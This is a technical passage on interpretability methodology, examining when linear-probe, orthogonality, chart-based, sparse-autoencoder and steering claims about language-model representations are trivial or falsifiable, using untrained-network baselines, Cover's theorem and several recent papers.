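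To test probes for the coordinates of places, the researchers kept the trained word embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomised the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and a probe on the last random layer still explained about 38%. Probes on the trained layers did only slightly better than the one on the embeddings. A probe can succeed because the words themselves carry the information, so its accuracy is weak evidence about what the layers have computed. The trained model may still have a direction for sentiment or location.

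Untrained networks do much worse on more demanding tests. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in individual coordinates of three language models, with 0.5 as the chance score.

| Model | Average score, trained | Average score, untrained | Features found in the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.68 | 11 of 175 |

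The difference may arise because a probe can use any direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, while this method has to use the coordinates as they are. The paper used only one set of random weights per model.

Lee and colleagues point out that beating a null model can rule out one account of how activations would look without linear representations, but can't confirm that the representations are linear. A curved representation would also beat an untrained network on many of these measures.

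### Few points in many dimensions

A probe can separate two groups of activations simply because there are few activations. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) explains the result that makes this precise. If p points in N dimensions have no special alignment, they can be labelled "yes" or "no" in 2ᵖ ways. C(p, N) is the number of these labellings for which some flat boundary through the origin separates the two groups.

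Suppose we add one more point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling of all the points. It extends to two if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts that point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so

C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

Repeating this step gives the formula

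C(p, N) = 2 × [C(p − 1 choose 0) + … + C(p − 1 choose N − 1)]

where "n choose i" is the number of ways to pick i things from n. For four points in the plane, this is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. In general, all labellings are separable if there are at most N points, and exactly half are if there are 2N. The change around that point is abrupt. In 4,096 dimensions, about 98% of labellings are separable for 8,000 points, but only about 1% for 8,400.

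Real activations often lie close to a lower-dimensional space, which lowers these numbers. Even so, when *RAPTOR* (2026) trained probes on few examples, a linear boundary perfectly separated those examples in 152 of 168 dataset-layer combinations. The labels were real, so part of this success may reflect the concepts. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would show how much.

The usual remedy is to test the probe on new texts, where a boundary fitted to shuffled labels is right only half the time. But if each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it recurs, a probe can memorise the words and do well on new sentences that reuse them. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which linear probes did well on random control tasks. Holding out whole contexts, as the transfer test does, guards against such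 memorisation better than holding out random sentences.

### Perpendicular by default

Claims that different concepts have perpendicular directions can be trivial for a similar reason. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√n. In the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B, the standard deviation is 0.022, so nearly all pairs of random vectors are within 4 degrees of perpendicular.

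In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues used this fact to challenge a later paper by Park and colleagues on hierarchies of concepts. Park and colleagues reported that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". They had first applied whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the model's output word vectors vary equally in every direction and also pushes them towards being perpendicular to one another. Golechha and colleagues found the same geometry for categories of random objects and for random, untrained word vectors.

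Suppose three arbitrary words have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the vector for a category is the average of its members, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The difference between the first word and the category is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which is perpendicular to the category's vector. The two are perpendicular whatever the words mean, because the result depends only on the category containing the word.

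One of the criticised paper's authors replied with new baselines in the comments on an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the directions remained perpendicular, because the shuffled categories still contained their subcategories. When they also estimated each category from separate data, only the real vectors still gave perpendicular directions. This is good evidence that the result is not due to chance or to simple overlap between categories. Another baseline, which gave each category a random parent, is less informative because, as Lee and colleagues note, a random child c and parent p have c · p ≈ 0, so (c − p) · p is about −p · p, which cannot be close to zero.

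*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found nearly perpendicular vectors in a model built only from how often words occur together. Shuffled baselines again gave different results, so the geometry reflects real regularities in language, but it need not come from a mechanism that handles hierarchies.

The choice of null can reverse the conclusion. Uselis and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12 between the directions of different concepts in trained vision encoders, and 0.32 in an untrained one. The concept directions were therefore closer to perpendicular in the trained encoders than in the untrained one. But random vectors in 768 dimensions, a common width for such encoders, have a typical cosine of 0.04, so by that standard the trained encoders' directions overlap more than chance would predict.

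### When a claim is falsifiable

Lee and colleagues intend their definition, which uses a single matrix W and a single offset b, to make linearity claims falsifiable. A researcher first fixes the model, the layer, the feature, the collection of texts and the tolerance. The feature includes both a rule that gives its correct value for each text and a way to score errors.

Suppose someone claims that a linear probe at layer 15 of a model can tell whether a news article mentions a cat, with at most 5% errors. Because they specified the feature in advance, they can't dismiss a counterexample afterwards. If the score is squared error, ordinary regression finds the best possible weights W and bias b, so an error above the tolerance on enough texts refutes the claim.

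Lee and colleagues' definition treats use separately. The model uses the representation if an intervention on the activation, specified by the researcher, changes the output as a real change in the feature would. The definition does not require a constant displacement. The rotating encoder satisfies the first part of the definition for texts with b = 0 or b = 1, because the weights (1, 1, 0) work for all of them.

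This definition excludes the form of the trivial local version in which every text has its own direction. But it still allows a researcher to choose a collection so narrow that smoothness guarantees success.

Suppose the activation is a single number h, the feature's value is h², and the texts have values of h spread evenly between 1 − r and 1 + r. The best linear probe then has an average squared error of 4r⁴/45. If the tolerance is 0.01, the claim is true for any r up to about 0.58, but false for r = 2, where the error is 1.4. Below about r = 0.087, even a probe that always gives the same answer is within the tolerance.

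Each of these claims is falsifiable in principle. But if r is small, anyone who knows that the function is smooth can predict the result without looking at the network. The result is also predictable if the collection has fewer texts than the layer has neurons, because Cover's theorem then all but guarantees a perfect probe. A tolerance can also be too generous. If only 3% of the articles mention a cat, a probe that always outputs "no" meets the 5% limit.

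Fixing the five items is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The collection also has to cover the concept's real range of values in widely different contexts, some of them held out, and it has to contain far more texts than dimensions. The tolerance has to be smaller than the error of a constant answer and the errors of the relevant null models. Researchers should make these choices before they see the results, because anyone who can narrow the collection afterwards can always find a region where the probe works.

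## How many local pieces a linear account may use

When a linear probe fails, a researcher can narrow the collection of texts until it works, or keep the texts and allow more directions. The extra directions can span one flat space, or each can apply only in its own region of activation space. Either account can fit any data with enough directions, so the strength of the claim depends on how many the researcher allows.

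### One plane instead of one line

Weekdays are represented in a circle, so no single direction means "later". But the circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. Engels and colleagues therefore treat the days as one two-dimensional feature, which can still behave linearly in Olah's sense.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) turns this reply into a general model. In this model, an activation is a sum of a few points, one from the manifold of each concept present, and each manifold lies in a small flat subspace. If every manifold is a straight ray, the model reduces to the original hypothesis. A concept takes up as many dimensions as its subspace has, which can be more than the manifold itself has. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional but needs a two-dimensional subspace.

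Any finite set of points lies in some subspace. Seven points always fit in a flat space of six dimensions, so "the days lie in a linear subspace" is trivially true unless the dimension is specified. The claim that the days lie in a plane could easily have been false, because seven arbitrary points in a space of thousands of dimensions almost never do.

The number of dimensions also affects whether a linear map for "one day later" is evidence of structure. If the seven days are evenly spaced in order around a circle in the plane, rotating by one seventh of a turn is a linear map that takes each day to the next. Affine maps of the plane can produce only 14 reorderings of these points, seven rotations and seven reflections. If the days are seven points in general position in six dimensions, some affine map produces each of the 5,040 possible reorderings, so finding one for "one day later" is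 no evidence of structure.

The subspace also has to be the part of the activation that the model uses. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circle's plane, and their results indicated that this was true in early layers.

The claim that a model uses a subspace, even a small one, is about the directions in which activations vary and doesn't determine where in the subspace they lie. For example, the plane of the circle also contains the circle's centre, which is equally far from every day on it.

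### Counting charts

A linear account can instead cover the curve with charts, each a short straight piece that applies in its own region. Suppose the curve is a circle of radius R and each chart is a segment of a tangent. At an angle φ from the point of contact, the distance between the circle and the tangent is R(1 − cos φ), or about Rφ²/2 for small φ. If the allowed error is 5% of the radius, each segment can extend 18.2 degrees to either side of the point of contact. It then covers 36.4 degrees, so ten segments cover the circle.

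The number of pieces needed depends on how they may be placed. If a segment can cut through the arc instead of touching it, the error is split between the two sides, and seven segments are enough.

For a surface of radius R, each flat patch again reaches about R√(2e), where e is the tolerance as a fraction of R. A k-dimensional patch covers an area proportional to the k-th power of that distance, so the number of patches grows roughly as e^(−k/2).

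| Tolerance | Tangent segments for a circle | Flat patches for a sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | at least 40 |
| 1.25% | 20 | at least 160 |
| 0.31% | 40 | at least 640 |

Dividing the tolerance by four doubles the number of local pieces needed for a curve, quadruples it for a surface, and multiplies it by 1,024 for a ten-dimensional manifold.

The number of pieces depends even more on whether the concepts' contributions add. If the weekday and the month each trace a circle and their contributions add, ten segments per circle are enough, for a total of 20. If the shape of one circle depends on the position along the other, about 10 × 10 = 100 patches are needed to cover the joint surface. With six such concepts, the total is 60 if their contributions add and about a million if the shape of each circle depends on the positions along all the others.

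Ten segments are not automatically better or worse than one plane. In a layer with thousands of neurons, the main cost of an account is the number of long vectors it has to specify:

| Account of the weekday circle | Vectors needed | Activations it allows |
|---|---|---|
| One plane | 3 (a centre and two directions) | Anything in the plane, including the centre |
| A circle in that plane | 3, plus a radius | Only the circle |
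| Ten tangent segments | 20 (a point and a direction each) | Only points within 5% of the circle |
| A list of the days | 7 | Only the seven days |

Ten segments are a poor summary of the weekdays because they need more vectors than a plain list of the days. For ages from 1 to 99, ten segments would need far fewer vectors than a list.

### When a set of charts makes a claim

A local account has content if it uses few charts, the researcher fixes them in advance, and a stated rule joins them. "Few" means fewer than the concept's values and far fewer than the texts. With one chart per text, the account becomes a collection like Golden's matrices, which exist for any function. Fixing the charts in advance stops the researcher from adding a chart whenever a test fails.

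The rule has to select a chart from the activation alone. If it uses the label "Monday" to choose the direction for "later", its input already includes the day that a probe is supposed to find. The rule also has to specify how a direction in one chart continues into the next. Otherwise, "later" could point towards Tuesday in one chart and towards Sunday in the next.

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) from earlier meets all these conditions, because the signs of x and y determine which of its four pieces applies, and neighbouring pieces agree at their boundary.

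In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) built a chart-based account of whole layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They divided activation space into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Each region has a centre and ten directions of variation, and a probability formula assigns activations to regions without using concept labels. They fitted each version to 100 million activations. Even with 32,000 regions, that is about 3,000 per region, so the regions can't simply memorise the data.

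However, a broad concept such as emotion covers several regions. Of the regions checked, 61% had the same theme as at least one of their three nearest neighbours. Steering towards a region's centre usually worked better than steering with features from sparse autoencoders, but using more regions did not consistently help.

They also tested whether the centres work without the local directions. In Gemma, they looked for the parts of the account that let them change a place's continent, country or language in the model's answers. The centres alone worked about as well as the full account. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, however, using only the centres cut accuracy from 80% to 39%. The local directions therefore mattered for answer positions but added almost nothing for places, where the account worked more like a list of centres than a set of linear approximations.

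### Probes along a curve

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested a small set of charts on a concept with a known scale. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution, so they could vary its mean and standard deviation and see how the activations changed.

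With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a smooth curve. The researchers trained a classifier at each layer to tell nine means apart, which gave one probe direction per mean. They call this family of directions a linear field probe. Its accuracy on new activations rose from 87% in the first layer to 99% in the last. Neighbouring means had similar probe directions, and the researchers could estimate a missing direction by interpolating between its neighbours.

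A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 did worse on pairs further from those values. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign of curvature, but it could also happen if the values lay on a straight line. The probe's boundary would be near 325, so it would place 400 and 450 on the same side and be right half the time unless someone moved the boundary. The paper does not describe moving it.

Probe directions that change gradually are not evidence of curvature either. Suppose the values 0, 1 and 2 have activations (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1). A classifier without offsets, like the one in the paper, can identify all three values using the weights (0, 0), (1, −0.5) and (2, −2). The last two weight vectors differ in direction by 18 degrees, even though the activations lie on a straight line. Sarfati and colleagues stress that the shape of the activations and the shape of the probes are separate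 matters.

Their steering experiment is better evidence. They moved last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 700, either in a straight line or along a smooth curve through the average activations for the means in between. On the straight path, the predicted distribution had become much wider by the time its mean reached 500, while on the curved path its width stayed close to the original.

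The widening along the straight path is due to how this model represents the distributions, and the task doesn't require it. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of a number n is −(n − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Averaging this over μ = 300 and μ = 700 gives the formula for μ = 500, with the same σ and a different constant. If the model's last-layer scores followed the formula exactly, the width would therefore have stayed the same along the straight path, apart from any effect of the final normalisation.

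The straight path may still stay within the region of ordinary activations. When the mean switched from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's own predictions also became wider for a while before settling. The model normally predicts wide distributions when its evidence conflicts.

The researchers also tested whether the mean and the standard deviation combine additively. They fitted one curve for each, added the curves, and compared the sum with the real averages. The match was poor, so separate charts for the two quantities do not cover the joint surface.

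A researcher who independently repeated the experiments found the same curves, similar probe accuracy, the same contrast between the two steering paths and the same failure of additivity. But the interpolated probe directions matched the trained ones much less closely than in the paper, even with the original code. This mismatch is important because interpolation is the rule that joins the probes into one account. The number of dimensions that the probes span in the last layer also changed with the algorithm used to fit them.

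### Sparse autoencoders and curved concepts

Sparse autoencoders build each activation from a few dictionary vectors, called atoms. Bhalla and colleagues asked whether these atoms can represent a curved concept compactly. They say a sparse autoencoder "captures" a manifold if one small group of atoms can reconstruct every point on it. Otherwise it "tiles" the manifold, with different atoms active in different parts.

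Two atoms span the plane of a circle, but most sparse autoencoders only add atoms, not subtract them, so two atoms can reach only a wedge of the plane. Three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart reach all of it, using two at a time. This divides the circle into three regions, each with an exact linear formula. A constant offset could move the whole circle into one wedge, but then texts that don't mention a weekday would need active atoms to cancel the offset.

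Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on concepts such as days, ages, temperatures and colours. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of atoms exceeded the dimension of the concept's flat subspace. The atoms overlapped heavily, and each responded to only part of the concept's range. The researchers call this "dilution". Some of the extra atoms may represent other things, such as the time of day, which the weekday prompts also mention.

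To represent calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some atoms that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. Adding these atoms together reduces the number of pieces needed. A full set of 30 atoms, ten for digits and 20 for decades, would cover 200 years.

Different autoencoders divided the same concept into atoms that matched poorly, but the coordinates they gave to positions along a manifold agreed closely. The boundaries between charts therefore depend on the method, while the curve that the charts cover is more likely to be a property of the model.

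The researchers also looked for a way to tell which atoms belong together. The angle between two atoms was a poor guide. Measuring which atoms tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for how often each is active, worked better. This method grouped the atoms for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. But Bhalla and colleagues consider it an unreliable workaround, because many atoms respond to a mixture of things.

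Their steering experiment is closer to using a small, fixed set of charts. They divided each concept's range into 5 to 10 parts, averaged the activations in each part and moved in straight lines from one average to the next. The model's outputs changed smoothly (temperature words, for example, moved through the range from "freezing" to "burning"), so short straight segments were enough for this purpose, although the researchers did not compare them with a smooth curve.

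### Flat and curved accounts compared

In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of finding a concept in activation space, including single directions, flat subspaces and a smooth curve. They drew random points from each representation, blended them into the activations for unrelated prompts, and had a language model grade the resulting texts. The score, from 0 to 2, combines how clearly the concept appears, how fluent the text is, how well it follows the prompt and how many different values of the concept appear.

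They tested the curve only on days of the week:

| Model | Best flat subspace | Curve, all seven days | Curve, some days left out | Asking for the concept in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.84 | 1.93 | 1.84 | 1.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.81 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.72 | 1.73 | 1.64 | 1.80 |

The paper describes the curve as the best method overall for days, but it clearly beat the flat subspaces only in Gemma. Even that comparison is biased toward the curve, because the researchers fitted the flat subspaces with some days missing. When they fitted the curve with days missing too, it never beat the flat subspaces. However, the first column shows the best of five flat methods for each model, which biases the comparison toward the flat subspaces.

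The score also doesn't measure whether a method captures the order of the days, which a curve is supposed to add and which distinguishes a circle from seven unrelated points. A method does well if the texts mention various days, whether or not neighbouring points produce neighbouring days.

Flat subspaces did much better than single directions, but largely because of where the researchers centred them. Across all six concepts in Gemma-3-1B, the flat methods averaged 1.54 to 1.59 when centred on the concept's average activation, while the two single-direction methods scored 1.04 and 0.68. Points scattered randomly in every direction around that average, with no subspace, still scored 1.39. In the other three models the scattered points did much worse, so the subspaces' directions mattered more.

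The comparison puts single directions at a disadvantage. Researchers normally add a steering vector to the activation, but Appapogu and colleagues replaced part of the activation with it because adding it produced less variety. However, a single vector for "animal" is not meant to produce many different animals.

### Maps without limits

If a researcher keeps adding charts, the account approaches the kind of unrestricted nonlinear map that, by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, can match any network to any algorithm. The theorem has five assumptions:

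- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

The second assumption almost always holds even for untrained transformers, if one ignores rounding.

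A lookup table shows why so little is needed. Each input has its own activation, so a table can identify the input from the activation and list the values that the algorithm's variables would have. When a researcher replaces one of those values, the table only has to return an activation that produces the output the algorithm would give. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The table has a row for every case and itself contains the algorithm's answers. In terms of charts, it uses one piece per input.

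The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained real maps and tested them on inputs not used in training. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the match between the network and the expected algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer held the intermediate results there. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. A conclusion about where a network stores something can therefore depend on which maps the researcher allows.

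For an algorithm that copies the first vector before comparing it, the match stayed near 50% with every kind of map, including the powerful ones. The researchers attribute this to the limited size of their maps, because the vector still seemed to be present in the activations.

Testing on new inputs did not solve the problem, because the researchers found the perfect match for untrained language models on sentences they had not used to fit the maps. That match also falls outside the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

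"This network implements this algorithm" and "this concept is locally linear" are therefore both incomplete claims unless they limit the map. A complete claim includes the permitted maps, such as one linear map, ten linear pieces or a two-layer nonlinear map, and an untrained network's score with the same maps. For example, in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map gave a near-perfect match even before training, while a linear map came close only once training was complete.
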